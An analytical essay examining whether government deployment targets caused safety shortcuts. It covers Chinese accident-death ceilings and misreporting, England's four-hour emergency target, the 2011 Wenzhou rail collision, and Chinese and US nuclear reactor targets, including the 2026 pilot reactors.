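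Bunching shows that people responded to a threshold, but doesn't show on its own that they falsified the count. Under the seven-day rule, keeping a patient alive is real medical care, even if officials do it for the sake of a statistic. Similarly, officials in a province close to its ceiling in November could have closed the worst mines until January, which would have saved lives and could also have produced a break at the end of the year. Showing falsification takes other evidence, such as the smaller break for accidents that are hard to hide.

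### Whether the death ceilings also saved lives

Fisman and Wang say they can't rule out real improvement. Most provinces reported deaths at 90% to 100% of their ceilings. They could have done this by preventing many deaths and hiding the last few, or by achieving nearly all of the reduction through hidden deaths while keeping totals high enough to avoid an audit. There were no reliable figures on safety spending or industrial output, which might have helped distinguish between these explanations.

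Comparisons with the United States suggest that concealment was widespread. China reported 98,738 road deaths in 2005, or 7.6 per 100,000 people, about half the American rate. Its reported rate of workplace deaths was almost the same as America's, although China was much poorer. These comparisons are crude because the countries differ in traffic and industry, but it's hard to believe that Chinese workplaces were as safe as American ones.

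Some provinces added "no safety, no promotion" rules, which made local officials' careers depend on meeting local ceilings on deaths. In provinces that adopted the rules during the study, the chance of exceeding a ceiling fell by about 10 percentage points, from 19%, though the estimate is only marginally significant. Among provinces that met their ceilings, those with the rules had almost the same spread of results as those without. A serious safety campaign should also have lowered deaths in provinces well below their ceilings, so the improved compliance looks more like better coordination of the figures than fewer accidents.

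The ceilings also had a ratchet effect, in which a province that reported 10% fewer deaths could expect a ceiling 5 or 6% lower the next year. This gave officials a reason to report some extra deaths in a good year, but Fisman and Wang found no sign that they did. Industrial deaths fell by more than about 10% as often after 2004 as before.

*Where Are the Missing Dead?* (Liu, 2023) distinguishes deaths that rival officials could see from those they couldn't. Officials compete for promotion, so they have reason to expose each other's lies, but they can do so only where accidents are visible. Liu used records of 13,350 accidents from 2000 to 2005 to compare changes in provinces affected by the new ceilings with changes in a control group. Reported deaths fell by 33.8% and accidents by 29.4%. The whole decline came from sectors where rival officials couldn't check. For road accidents, which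 happen in public, Liu's estimate is too imprecise to show whether deaths rose or fell.

This suggests that much of the fall was false, but officials may simply find it easier to make a mine safer than a road. The records were also incomplete, and when Liu analysed them by month instead of by year, the overall effect was close to zero. Fisman and Wang also found a break at the ceiling for road deaths between 2005 and 2012, so peers can't have prevented all false reporting of those deaths.

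Other work suggests that safety targets can do some good. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) found that workers at politically connected firms died at two to three times the rate of those at other firms, and that the gap was smaller where officials' promotion depended on safety targets. Major accidents fell from 223 in 2017 to 39 in 2022 after a later reform of accountability rules, according to *How Zero-Tolerance Accountability Rules Can Produce "Lying Flat" Officials*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre.

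### The four-hour target in English hospitals

The best evidence that a harsh target can save lives comes from England. From 2004, hospitals had to discharge, admit or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government later lowered the target to 95%. Managers who did badly risked being fired, according to *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). Bevan and Hood called this style of government "targets and terror".

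*Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* sorts measures of health care into three groups. Managers can read a few measures, such as waiting times, directly. A larger number, such as death rates, can prompt an investigation but often raise false alarms or miss real problems. The third group covers the clinical quality of much of health care, for which there is no usable data. Doctors might therefore meet a waiting-time target by rushing the care that nobody measures. They could also admit a patient to a ward after three hours and 55 minutes just to avoid missing the target.

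Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, tested what happened to those patients. They also used bunching, but to work out which patients the target affected and how much sooner they left. Without a target, the number of patients leaving should change smoothly from one minute to the next, but the target makes departures pile up just before four hours. The researchers estimated the smooth curve and compared it with the actual departures.

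The affected patients spent 21 minutes less in the emergency department. Doctors also treated them more intensively and admitted more of them, so the target distorted medical decisions. Yet mortality fell by 14%. The four-hour count didn't include deaths, so a hospital could not have met its target by misreporting them.

Gruber and colleagues think that shorter waits, not the extra admissions, saved the lives. The patient groups whose waits fell most also had the largest falls in mortality, while groups with larger increases in admissions did not have larger falls. They say in their VoxEU summary that this comparison is not causal, so the reason for the fall in deaths is less certain than the fall itself.

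In England, patient departures cluster just before four hours, much as Chinese provinces cluster just below their death ceilings. But many of the patients in England really did leave sooner, and only a measure outside the target could show that they were better off.

### What carries over to deployment targets

The Chinese studies are most relevant to deployment programmes where officials' careers depend on the result. They suggest looking for harm in minor accidents and lightly supervised industries, because officials under pressure may still work hard to prevent a disaster that would end their careers. A programme with no major accidents could still have a growing number of minor ones.

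The sizes of these effects don't carry over to railways and reactors. A mayor can raise reported growth through almost any activity in the city, or by altering an estimate that outsiders can't easily check. A railway ministry has to produce track, which people can visit and measure. Fabricated figures should therefore be rarer for railways and reactors than for GDP, and more tempting where the count depends on surveys, paperwork or a loose definition. But a ministry that can't invent track also has fewer ways to catch up when it falls behind, so it may have more reason to shorten its tests.

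The English result applies to other targets only where delay itself does harm. Patients can die from waiting too long, so a target that shortens the wait can save lives even if it distorts some decisions. Replacing a polluting technology sooner may bring a similar benefit. Starting an untested reactor a month earlier brings much less benefit, unless it replaces something dangerous, and engineers might have used that month to find faults.

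The statistical methods also need many results to compare. Fisman and Wang had data from 31 provinces over eight years. A single national target with one deadline produces only one result, and a bunching test cannot show whether that result is suspicious. If provinces or firms have their own quotas and the government publishes their separate figures, investigators can check whether unusually many results fall just past the quota. For a single national programme, they have to rely on construction schedules, test records and what engineers wrote at the time.

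## High-speed rail in China and the Wenzhou collision

China built its high-speed railway through a single national programme with a government deployment target. On 23 July 2011, a bullet train ran into the back of another near the eastern city of Wenzhou. Government investigators traced the collision to signalling equipment that went into service without adequate tests. It is harder to establish whether the tests were inadequate because of the target.

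### The plan and the minister

In the autumn of 2008, to try to ward off the global recession, the government raised its 2020 target for dedicated passenger line from 12,000 to 16,000 kilometres, within a total railway network of 120,000 kilometres. *Boss Rail* (Osnos, 2012) reports that the government more than doubled spending on high-speed rail at the same time. By 2010 funding for railway projects had passed $100 billion a year. The Ministry of Railways planned to open 30,000 kilometres of new line of all kinds and invest 2.8 trillion yuan from 2011 to 2015, according to the Zhengzhou Evening News (2011).

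Liu Zhijun, minister of railways from 2003 to February 2011, was responsible for these numbers. His policy of "leapfrog development" meant catching up with foreign railways in one jump instead of step by step. To finish the first route by 2008, he had crews and engineers work in shifts around the clock. When Zhao Jian, a professor at a Beijing transport university, publicly objected to the pace, Liu summoned him and advised him to keep quiet.

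Liu also had reasons to hurry that were unrelated to the 2020 target. Land, labour and materials were getting more expensive, so building early was cheaper. He was also ambitious. Wang Mengshu, deputy chief of the committee that investigated the crash, told Osnos that Liu had been preparing to bribe his way into higher office, eventually the Politburo. Given that ambition, he had more to gain from opening lines soon than from reaching a total due in 2020.

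### How the collision happened

A railway divides its track into sections, and an electrical circuit runs through the rails of each one. When a train enters a section, its wheels short the circuit and the signalling shows the section as occupied. The design is meant to be fail-safe, so a broken circuit should also show the section as occupied and stop trains instead of letting them through.

At about 19:30, during a storm with up to 50 lightning strikes a minute, a strike blew a fuse in the LKD2-T1 train control equipment for Wenzhou South station. The equipment did not fail safe and kept showing one section of track as clear, whether or not a train was there. Zang Kai, a station technician, noticed that three other track circuits were malfunctioning but missed the one for this section because it seemed to be working.

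Two late trains were heading for that section. D3115, with 1,072 passengers, reached the station before it at 19:51, and D301, with 558 people aboard, followed at 20:12. Zhang Hua, the dispatcher in Shanghai, knew about the signal trouble. He told D3115's driver to go ahead and, if he met red lights, to drive by sight at under 20 km/h.

In the faulty section, D3115's automatic protection system stopped the train, and the driver couldn't restart it for more than seven minutes. He called the dispatcher six times and the station called him three times, but every call failed, according to Li, Tang and colleagues in *A Hybrid Human and Organisational Analysis Method for Railway Accidents*.

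At 20:24 Zhang cleared D301 to follow D3115. His screen showed the track as empty. He was working a 12-hour shift and had dealt with eight other trains in the few minutes since sending D3115 off. He didn't tell D301's driver about the signal fault. About five minutes later D3115 slowly entered the next section, where the circuits worked, and appeared on the dispatchers' screens. One of them radioed a warning to D301, but the line cut off in mid-sentence. At 20:30:05 D301 hit D3115 at 99 km/h with its emergency brakes on, and several carriages went off the viaduct. *Has the Wenzhou Train Crash Derailed China's High-Speed Railway Plan?* (Yang and Cao, 2012) gives the toll as 40 dead and 172 injured, though some counts of the injured are as high as 192.

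Staff could have prevented the crash by stopping all trains on the line at any point in the hour between the lightning strike and the collision. Wang said the maintenance workers didn't know their jobs well enough and "didn't dare" stop the train.

Deadline pressure may have added to that fear. A month earlier the government had opened the Beijing–Shanghai line in time for the Communist Party's 90th anniversary, after cutting a year from the construction schedule. Delays and power failures followed. Managers had warned high-speed staff that further delays would affect their bonuses, a ministry manager told Osnos. This pressure concerned punctuality rather than construction, but the rushed opening had helped to create it.

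### How untested equipment reached the track

China Railway Signal and Communication Corporation (CRSC), a state-owned company, developed the LKD2-T1 equipment in six months, starting in June 2007. One CRSC subsidiary designed it and another manufactured it. CRSC was also the contractor responsible for making all the signalling on the Ningbo–Wenzhou line work together.

Li and colleagues note that this type of equipment had to meet safety integrity level 4, the strictest grade. That generally means a dangerous failure less than once in about 11,000 years of continuous running. Engineers have to work out what happens when each part fails, and then test it, because watching a machine run for a few months can't confirm such a low rate.

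CRSC's design institute set up no formal development team and failed to carry out a comprehensive assessment or proper testing, according to Han, who reported on the inquiry's findings for a railway trade journal. Investigators also found that CRSC's own inspection had been "lax" and that the office in charge had lost files. The equipment nevertheless passed inspection in 2008 and won first prize that year in an industry award for new technology. Railway builders then installed it across the country.

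The ministry could have caught the problem when it took bids, inspected the product or approved the installation. Investigators criticised its work at all three stages and found that it had allowed CRSC's equipment into Wenzhou South before it had been sufficiently tested. *Design Flaws Cited in Deadly Train Crash in China* (LaFraniere, 2011) reports that they found irregularities in the bidding and substandard safety inspections.

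The line opened on 28 September 2009, according to Railway Gazette, and the fatal collision happened almost 22 months later. Until then the control equipment seemed to work, because the flaw mattered only when a particular part failed while a train was standing in a particular place. That good record was therefore very weak evidence that the missing tests had been unnecessary.

One of the four questions to ask of a target is which step changed and when, and the answer here is fairly clear. CRSC and the ministry neglected testing at some point between June 2007 and September 2009. CRSC's six months of development ended around the end of 2007, most of a year before the government raised the target to 16,000 kilometres and released the stimulus money. The higher target therefore can't have rushed the design, although it may have hurried the inspection and installation.

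### What the inquiry found and whom it blamed

The State Council, China's cabinet, released the investigators' report on 28 December 2011. The investigators held 54 officials responsible. Caixin's *July 23 Train Crash Report Released* (2011) lists the three they blamed most: Liu; Zhang Shuguang, the ministry's deputy chief engineer; and Ma Cheng, the head of CRSC. The investigators cleared both drivers and found that the trains had been working properly.

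None of those three was in a position to object. *Wenzhou train crash 'due to design failures'* (Xin, 2011) reports that Liu and Zhang had lost their posts before the crash, while under investigation for corruption, and that Ma had died of a heart attack in August. Many Chinese internet users complained that the investigators put too much blame on officials who were already in custody over other matters.

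Accounts of the report differ on how firmly the investigators blamed haste. China Real Time Report's *Wenzhou's Black Box* (2011) says the investigators discussed how building quickly had made the system unsafe. Railway Gazette says they discussed whether rapid construction "may have contributed" to faults in the safety systems. Neither account mentions a finding that anyone cut a test short to meet a deadline.

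Yang and Cao report that the government admitted expanding the network too quickly. The admission is significant because the government had promoted the railway as a national triumph. But it concerns the network as a whole, and it was convenient because the minister most closely associated with speed had already left office.

The investigators didn't say exactly how lightning could disable the device, which lines of code sent the false messages, or whether other stations had the same fault. The ministry's later actions suggest that some did, because it also modified the controls on two other railway lines, one between Guangzhou and Zhuhai and one on the island of Hainan.

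### Was it the target?

The best evidence that haste led to the missing tests comes from people who worked on the railway. CRSC had about 1,300 engineers, and they couldn't keep up with their workload. One of them told Osnos he wasn't surprised to learn that the job had been rushed. Another engineer, who had helped build the railway, couldn't say which step had suffered, "because the whole process was compressed, from beginning to end". Both men spoke anonymously after the crash, so their testimony is weaker than a dated memo would be. But it fits what the investigators found at CRSC, and neither man had an obvious reason to invent it.

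The haste does not show that the national target was to blame, however. CRSC designed the equipment in 2007, thirteen years before the target fell due. The target was also not demanding, since China already had about 8,500 kilometres of high-speed line in 2011 and could have reached 16,000 by the end of 2020 by adding fewer than 800 a year. By the end of 2015 China had 19,000 kilometres of high-speed line, out of 121,000 kilometres of railway in total (Li et al.). Even if definitions of high-speed vary somewhat, China passed both of its 2020 targets about five years early.

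A deadline that loose seems unlikely to have forced anyone to skip a test. If deadlines did compromise safety, they were probably the nearer opening dates of particular lines. The Beijing–Shanghai line shows that the ministry was willing to shorten a schedule for a political anniversary. But none of these accounts cites a document showing that the Ningbo–Wenzhou line's opening date shortened its tests.

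Corruption is another possible explanation. Osnos describes cases in which officials cut the bidding period from five days to 13 hours, and others in which construction began before the bidding. The state press alleged that Liu took a 4% kickback on railway deals. Corruption could explain why the ministry bought poor equipment, but not so easily why CRSC's engineers didn't test their own product. A 13-hour bidding period would also suit an official in a hurry as well as one with a favoured supplier, so it is weak evidence of corruption. The stimulus probably worsened both haste and corruption by giving officials more money to spend in less time.

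The lack of outside supervision better explains why nobody stopped the equipment before it was installed. CRSC companies designed, made and installed it, and the ministry that approved it also wanted the line open. There was no independent check, meaning a safety test done or confirmed by someone who gains nothing from meeting the target. In a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Dong (2012) found that the ministry and its subordinate bodies had not analysed hazards systematically and seemed to have no clear policy for when performance and safety conflicted. Dong recommended a separate train safety authority.

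This weakness also affected the older network. In 2008 a crash on the Jiaoji line killed 72 people and injured 416. The ministry evidently had trouble running trains safely even where it had no new track to open, which suggests that some of the danger would have existed without the target. The comparison is imperfect because Liu also ran the older lines.

New technology also played a part. Chinese engineers had developed the line's train control system after studying a European one, and in the days after the crash the Zhengzhou Evening News reported experts' complaints that the ministry's automatic signalling was still immature. Inexperience might explain the designers' mistake, but it is a poor excuse for not looking for it, because fail-safe track circuits date from the nineteenth century and thunderstorms and blown fuses are ordinary events.

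The evidence suggests that a hurried ministry overloaded its supplier and had nobody independent to check the work. The national target probably mattered more for giving Liu the authority and money to build as fast as he liked than for setting a deadline. China might well have built quickly without the target. Yang and Cao point out that the country's railways had lagged behind the economy since 1978 and were struggling to meet basic demand.

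### What changed after the crash

Some of the reforms began before the crash. In April 2011 Sheng Guangzu, Liu's successor, announced that the fastest trains would slow from 350 to 300 km/h. Yoshiyuki Kasai, the chairman of a Japanese railway company, had said that China was running trains 25% faster than Japan allowed for similar designs. On 10 August, as Xin records, the State Council decided to lower the speeds of high-speed trains, and the limit for the second tier fell from 250 to 200 km/h. Slower trains give drivers and dispatchers more time to react, but D301 was travelling at only 99 km/h when it crashed.

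Other measures addressed the cause of the collision more directly. The ministry ordered a two-month safety check and recalled the flawed signalling equipment. It also recalled 54 bullet trains to test sensors that could make them stop unnecessarily. The government suspended approvals of new high-speed lines, much as it had paused reactor approvals in March after the Fukushima accident.

The pause was short. Two days after the investigators reported, state media announced approval of a $1.4 billion line from Xi'an to its airport, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Report Blames Control System Flaws for Chinese High-Speed Rail Crash* (2012).

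Money had as much to do with the slowdown as safety did. The ministry planned to cut investment by 15% in 2012, to 400 billion yuan. By June 2011 it already owed 2.1 trillion yuan, nearly 50% more than at the end of 2009, and Yang and Cao say this financing crisis also slowed construction. Because the crash and the debts came at the same time, the spending cut is not good evidence that officials had decided to build more carefully.

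The most important change came in March 2013, when the government abolished the Ministry of Railways. A new state company, China Railway Corporation, took over building and running the railway, with Sheng as its first general manager. A separate body under the Ministry of Transport became responsible for safety regulation. This was close to what Dong had recommended, although the company and its regulator still answered to the same government.

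### A larger network with a better record

The government went on setting targets after the crash, including one in 2016 for 30,000 kilometres of high-speed rail by 2020. The network passed 50,000 kilometres at the end of 2025, about six times its length at the time of the crash. No other high-speed crash in China has caused deaths on a similar scale to Wenzhou, though in 2022 a bullet train hit a mudslide in Guizhou and derailed, killing the driver.

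This is evidence against the simplest version of the critics' claim, that a large target and fast construction are enough to produce disasters, because China kept both and the disasters did not follow. The record fits the view that the danger came from untested equipment and a ministry that supervised itself, but it also fits the view that engineers became more experienced. The reforms and the experience came at the same time, so the record can't show how much each contributed.

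Luck is a third possibility. Gerald Ollivier, a World Bank specialist in Beijing, estimated that the network carried at least 400 million passengers a year around the time of the crash. Over four years that would be about 1.6 billion trips, with one fatal collision. Li and colleagues put high-speed traffic at more than 1.1 billion trips a year by 2015. If traffic had stayed at that level, the next ten years would have added 11 billion trips.

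If the risk per trip had never changed and one such collision occurred in those 12.6 billion trips, the chance of it falling in the first 1.6 billion would be 1.6 ÷ 12.6, or about one in eight. The later record therefore suggests that the railway became safer, but one collision is too few to be sure.

Ollivier estimated that the early high-speed trains were at least a hundred times safer than travelling by car, and pointed out that 40 people, the number who died at Wenzhou, die on China's roads every five or six hours. By those figures, if a slower programme had put 4% of one year's passengers into cars instead, about 40 more people would have died. Most passengers would probably have taken ordinary trains or planes, so a delay would have led to fewer extra deaths, but still some.

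Japan is a harder standard to meet, because its high-speed trains had recorded only one fatality in 47 years, a passenger caught in a closing door. China could have kept the 2020 target and most of the construction schedule, and held back one piece of signalling equipment until someone outside CRSC and the ministry had tested what it did when a fuse blew.

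## Nuclear targets in China and the United States

China also had a nuclear target for 2020, which grew even faster than its target for high-speed track. In 2007 the government planned to have 40 gigawatts (GW) of reactors running by 2020, with another 18 GW under construction. Within three years officials were talking about 70 to 80 GW, and some had suggested 120. After the Fukushima accident in Japan, the government settled on 58 GW. China had about 50 GW running at the end of 2020.

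In May 2025, President Trump set a much smaller target for the United States with a much nearer date, asking for three test reactors by 4 July 2026. China gave up part of its target, whereas the American government kept its date and rewrote the safety rules.

### Warnings from inside the Chinese state

Zhang Guobao, who ran China's National Energy Administration, warned in 2009 against building reactors too quickly. His agency was in charge of expanding the industry, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger. The State Council Research Office, which advises China's cabinet, gave a more detailed warning in January 2011, as World Nuclear News reported in *Maintain nuclear perspective, China told*. China then had 13 reactors in operation, totaling just over 10 GW. The government had approved 32 more, and builders had started on 25.

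The office's first worry was old designs. It counted 57 existing or planned "Generation-II" units, and no other country was building them in such numbers. The government had meant to rely on the AP1000, a newer American design, but Chinese suppliers kept having quality problems with its parts, so companies ordered more of the older units. The target probably made older designs more tempting, because it counted gigawatts regardless of design.

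By the office's figures, the newer designs were about 100 times safer. If an older reactor has a 1 in 20,000 chance of a severe accident each year, 57 of them running for 60 years would have about a 16% chance of at least one. For reactors 100 times safer, the chance would be about 0.2%. But these calculations assume that the parts work as designed, and a new reactor full of badly made parts could lose much of its advantage. Companies therefore had some safety grounds for choosing a design their suppliers could build well.

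The office's second worry was the size of the regulator's staff. Most countries, it said, had 30 to 40 regulatory staff for each reactor. China's National Nuclear Safety Administration had about 1,000 people, or 77 for each reactor then running, but that ratio would fall to 22 once companies finished the 32 approved reactors. A fleet of about 100 reactors would need 3,000 to 4,000 staff. The office thought the regulator's staff had to more than quadruple by 2020.

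A government can't hire that many qualified people quickly. Technical training in the industry took four to eight years, a safety culture took longer to develop, and the regulator paid less than the companies did. The office also thought the regulator lacked independence and recommended placing it directly under the State Council.

Some of the pressure to build came from companies and regions. The office wanted the government to restrain those whose enthusiasm for nuclear plants went beyond the national interest. China's economic growth targets followed a similar pattern, with lower levels of government setting higher targets than the levels above them.

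Accounts differ on the ceiling the office proposed. World Nuclear News reports 100 GW of total capacity in 2020, enough to match the United States. Others report 70 GW in operation and 30 GW under construction. Both total 100 GW, but the second version is probably more exact, because Chinese plans usually listed the two categories separately. The 2007 plan listed 40 GW in operation and 18 GW under construction, and the plan that followed Fukushima listed 58 GW and 30 GW.

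How cautious the advice was depends on this difference. A ceiling of 100 GW in operation would have been well above the 70 to 80 GW that officials had been discussing, and cautious only compared with 120 GW. A ceiling of 70 GW in operation would have been a modest cut.

### The halt after Fukushima

On 16 March 2011, five days after the tsunami hit Fukushima, China's State Council stopped approving new reactors until it had a safety plan. Work continued on the 25 reactors already under construction. Inspectors spent about nine months checking the country's finished and unfinished reactors. They judged that the reactors broadly met standards but asked for improvements, including better flood protection.

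China resumed approving nuclear projects in late 2012 on stricter terms, which World Nuclear News described in *China's emerging nuclear power policy*. The government would approve only a "small number" of projects a year, whereas builders had started nine reactors in 2009 and ten in 2010. It would accept only Generation-III designs, which ruled out most of the 50 or more older CPR-1000 units that companies had been planning. It also appeared to have ruled out inland sites until at least 2015, which delayed three plants due to have four AP1000s each.

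China had 50 GW of nuclear capacity at the end of 2020, about 14% less than the new target but a quarter more than the original target of 40 GW. The government had chosen to miss the new target, which is one of the five possible responses to a target. No Chinese power reactor had a serious accident in those years.

China's experience shows that a government can slow down even after officials have spent years raising their ambitions, but not that internal warnings are enough to make it do so. The government's restriction to newer designs was close to what the Research Office had recommended, but it came only after three reactors had melted down in Japan. Nobody can know whether the government would have taken the advice without the meltdowns.

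### Three test reactors by Independence Day

Trump's order, *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (Federal Register, 2025), set no penalty for missing the date, but the target was demanding. Kathryn Huff, a former head of the Energy Department's nuclear office, said research reactors usually take at least two years from the start of construction. In November 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright expected only one or two of the reactors to be ready by then, according to Exchange Monitor's *Up to 4 pilot reactors to go critical by July*.

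Companies could miss the date without much harm. Radiant, one of the firms in the programme, said openly in June 2026 that it would probably be late. Wright and his officials had the most at stake, and they also decided whether the reactors were safe to start. In February Wright had publicly promised that "multiple" reactors would be critical before 4 July.

### How the Energy Department replaced the usual regulator

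A company normally needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build a commercial reactor in the United States. Before 1975, a single agency both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress created the NRC as an independent regulator partly to end that conflict of interest, as former NRC chair Allison Macfarlane explained in Michigan Public's *Trump's rush to build nuclear reactors across the U.S. raises safety worries*.

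The Energy Department kept the power to regulate its own reactors, which were mostly for research and weapons work on government land. Trump's order extended this exception to private companies by declaring that testing advanced reactors under the department's control, without selling electricity from them, counts as research. The department could therefore authorise reactors that private companies had designed and built, and the companies would not need an NRC licence until they wanted to sell power.

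In June 2025 the department's officials explained the new Reactor Pilot Program to company heads at the offices of the industry's main lobby group. They offered a faster way to get approval, but no money. Seth Cohen, a department lawyer, told the companies that officials would make sure the government was "no longer a barrier". In August the department picked 11 projects from ten companies.

The two regulators treated Oklo, one of the ten, very differently. In 2022 the NRC rejected Oklo's application for its Aurora reactor, citing gaps in its description of possible accidents. The Energy Department accepted three Oklo reactors into the pilot, including a test version of the same design. Wright sat on Oklo's board until he became energy secretary. Oklo says that it won its place in an open competition, that it never stopped its safety analysis, and that it will seek an NRC licence for the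 first Aurora. None of its reactors had started by 4 July.

About 30 department experts reviewed the designs, with a dozen more on loan from the NRC. The department tried to add resources as well as changing the rules, and in November 2025 it asked university reactor staff to volunteer to help speed up the reviews. But each applicant also had a "Concierge Team" to hurry its application, and the team's members reported directly to Wright. Reviewers who found a problem in late June would have known that their boss had promised a result within days.

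Even the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear energy, warned in *Making DOE's Nuclear Reactor Pilot Program Work* that the schedule put "extraordinary pressure" on the department's licensing staff to approve designs that might need more work.

### What the rewritten rules cut

The department governs its reactors partly through regulations and partly through internal directives called orders, which, unlike regulations, it can change without public notice. In the second half of 2025 it rewrote more than a dozen of these orders for the pilot. Brumfiel (2026), in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*, reported for the broadcaster NPR that the rewrite cut over 750 pages, leaving about a third of the original text.

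Well over half of the missing pages concerned security. Officials had merged seven security directives, totaling more than 500 pages, into one 23-page order. They removed limits on guards' working hours and detailed requirements for firearms training and emergency drills. Whole chapters on physical barriers and on securing nuclear material shrank to bullet points.

Other cuts removed less text but concerned the reactor more directly. The department dropped the rule that an engineer must take responsibility for each critical safety system. It raised the radiation dose that a worker can receive before officials have to open an accident investigation. It also replaced a ban on most discharges of radioactive material into public sewers with a recommendation that operators avoid them.

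The most disputed change was to ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"), a principle that requires operators to keep radiation as far below the legal limit as they reasonably can. Without it the limit still applies, but a company can design a plant with less concrete shielding or have its workers do longer shifts. Huff thinks some operators have applied the principle too strictly and that ALARA is worth reconsidering. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist, agreed that it costs the industry money but didn't think it had caused great problems.

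Page counts are a crude measure of safety because long rules can be repetitive, but shorter rules aren't always easier to follow. Christopher Hanson, who chaired the NRC until Trump fired him in 2025, pointed out that contractors had at least known how to comply with the detailed version. Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer, feared that companies relying on the looser text about sewers might break the Clean Water Act, which still applied.

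The ten companies saw the new rules months before the public did. According to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026), the department published the rules about a month after Brumfiel's report, and told NPR so in reply to a freedom of information request. The department said it had shared early copies with companies as part of an "iterative effort". The copies NPR had obtained weren't marked as drafts and had "Approved" on their covers.

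Huff was open to changing ALARA, but she called the environmental changes a loosening that she would have wanted the public to discuss. Secrecy also kept outside experts from telling the department which cuts were harmless before reviewers began using the new rules.

### Whether the deadline caused the cuts

The documentary evidence linking these changes to the order is much stronger than any evidence linking the Wenzhou signalling faults to China's railway target. Trump gave the department 90 days, until late August 2025, to revise its rules to "significantly expedite" approvals. Officials had begun removing ALARA from the new orders by August, months before Wright formally approved ending it in January 2026. The department also said it wanted a framework to speed up its reviews.

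It is less certain that the July date caused these cuts. The 90-day instruction covered all advanced reactors under the department's control, and a separate aim was to have test reactors running within two years of a complete application. The department also kept cutting rules after the deadline. In August 2026 it announced "Project Velocity", which revised 46 directives and cancelled four others for its laboratories, weapons plants and other sites, none of which had to meet the July deadline. The administration wanted fewer rules in any case. Without the date, it might have made many of the same cuts more slowly, perhaps with more time for objections.

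Dropping the requirement for an engineer responsible for each safety system looks more like a safety shortcut than any of the other cuts, because that engineer's job was to understand how a failure could lead to a severe accident. The department has called the rules it cut "unnecessary" and maintains that safety is still its top priority. Its case would be stronger if it published an order-by-order analysis of what each missing requirement had been preventing.

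### What zero-power criticality means

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Let k be the average number of further splits that each one causes. If a reactor starts with N splits, then after n rounds it has

N × kⁿ

After 100 rounds, the reaction falls to about 37% of its starting level if k is 0.99 and grows to 2.7 times that level if k is 1.01. A reactor is critical when k is exactly 1, so the reaction stays at the same level.

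A reactor can be critical while producing one watt or a billion. In a zero-power test, operators keep the reaction so weak that it gives off almost no heat, and the reactor generates no electricity. This lets them check their calculations about the amount and arrangement of the fuel. They learn very little about whether the cooling system works, how the materials behave when hot, or what happens to the heat that fuel keeps producing after a shutdown, which is the heat that melted the fuel at Fukushima.

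A zero-power test is also much less dangerous than running at full power, because the fuel builds up little of the radioactive material that can make an accident serious. Counting zero-power tests toward the target may therefore have protected safety, because companies could meet the date while putting few people at risk. If Trump had asked for three reactors at full power by 4 July, companies would have had to miss the target or take far greater risks.

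### Four reactors and three ways to count them

Four reactors went critical by the deadline. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department Continues to Deliver on President Trump's Directive* (2026) gives the dates and places.

| Reactor | Company | Critical in 2026 | Programme | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0 | Antares Nuclear | 4 June | Reactor Pilot Program | Idaho National Laboratory |
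| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | 18 June | Reactor Pilot Program | San Rafael Energy Lab, Utah |
| Unity | Deployable Energy | 30 June | Nuclear Energy Launch Pad | Idaho National Laboratory |
| Aalo-X | Aalo Atomics | 4 July | Reactor Pilot Program | Idaho National Laboratory |

All four were zero-power demonstrations. The American Nuclear Society's *Aalo Atomics achieves criticality on July 4* describes Aalo's reactor as a full-scale zero-power version of a planned 10-megawatt plant. Valar soon began producing heat, which NPR put at tens of kilowatts in its article and around a hundred in its broadcast. Valar ultimately wants to produce 5 megawatts of electricity.

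None of this was misreporting in itself. The order asked for criticality, and zero-power criticality meets that requirement. An official had also told a Senate committee in March that the reactors wouldn't produce power.

Whether the goal was met depends on which reactors count. Trump had told Wright to create a pilot programme for reactors "outside the National Laboratories" and to approve at least three under it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Streamlines Nuclear Reactor Testing* (2025) likewise described the goal as at least three reactors outside the laboratories. The total is four if it includes every reactor that the department authorised, three if it includes only those in the pilot, and one if it includes only pilot reactors outside a national laboratory.

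On 1 July the Department of Energy (2026) announced that Unity had fulfilled the order. By then only two pilot reactors had gone critical. The department had rejected Deployable's application to join the pilot in August 2025, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Energy & Radwaste Monitor*. Deployable later entered through the Launch Pad, a successor programme that the department created in March 2026. Nuclear News, in *Deployable Energy achieves criticality at INL* (2026), said that the order's spirit had been met but that its letter "may not yet have been".

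Aalo succeeded three days later, which brought the pilot's own total to three. The announcement had therefore been premature, but it was now correct, at least about the programme. A department blog post, *EM Specialists Help DOE Achieve Criticality Milestones for Advanced Reactors* (2026), then credited all four reactors to the pilot. But the department's list of the ten pilot companies, republished less than two weeks later, doesn't include Deployable.

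The department has a weaker case on location. It could argue that a private company's reactor on laboratory land is still outside the laboratory's own research programme. In June 2025 its officials told companies that the pilot would include reactors away from the laboratories, which suggests they never thought every reactor had to be away from them. Yet the Department of Energy (2026) called Ward 250 the first reactor it had authorised that was built outside a national laboratory, which implies that the other three were inside one.

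So the department met the order's terms on number but not on location. Idaho National Laboratory has decades of experience with test reactors, and its site is remote and guarded, so a company that moved there to save time may also have reduced the risk to the public. The department should still have said that it had changed what it was counting. Its 1 July announcement did name Unity's programme and site, so readers could check the claim against the order, which they cannot do when an official invents a unit.

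### The case for the pilot and Edwin Lyman's criticism

Supporters see the pilot as a return to building prototypes. The Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors* argues that American nuclear companies had become used to making a design's first commercial plant its first real test. Any unsolved problems then appeared when they were most expensive to fix, as with two AP1000 reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. A prototype can reveal a badly fitting part or an impractical assembly step while the stakes are low.

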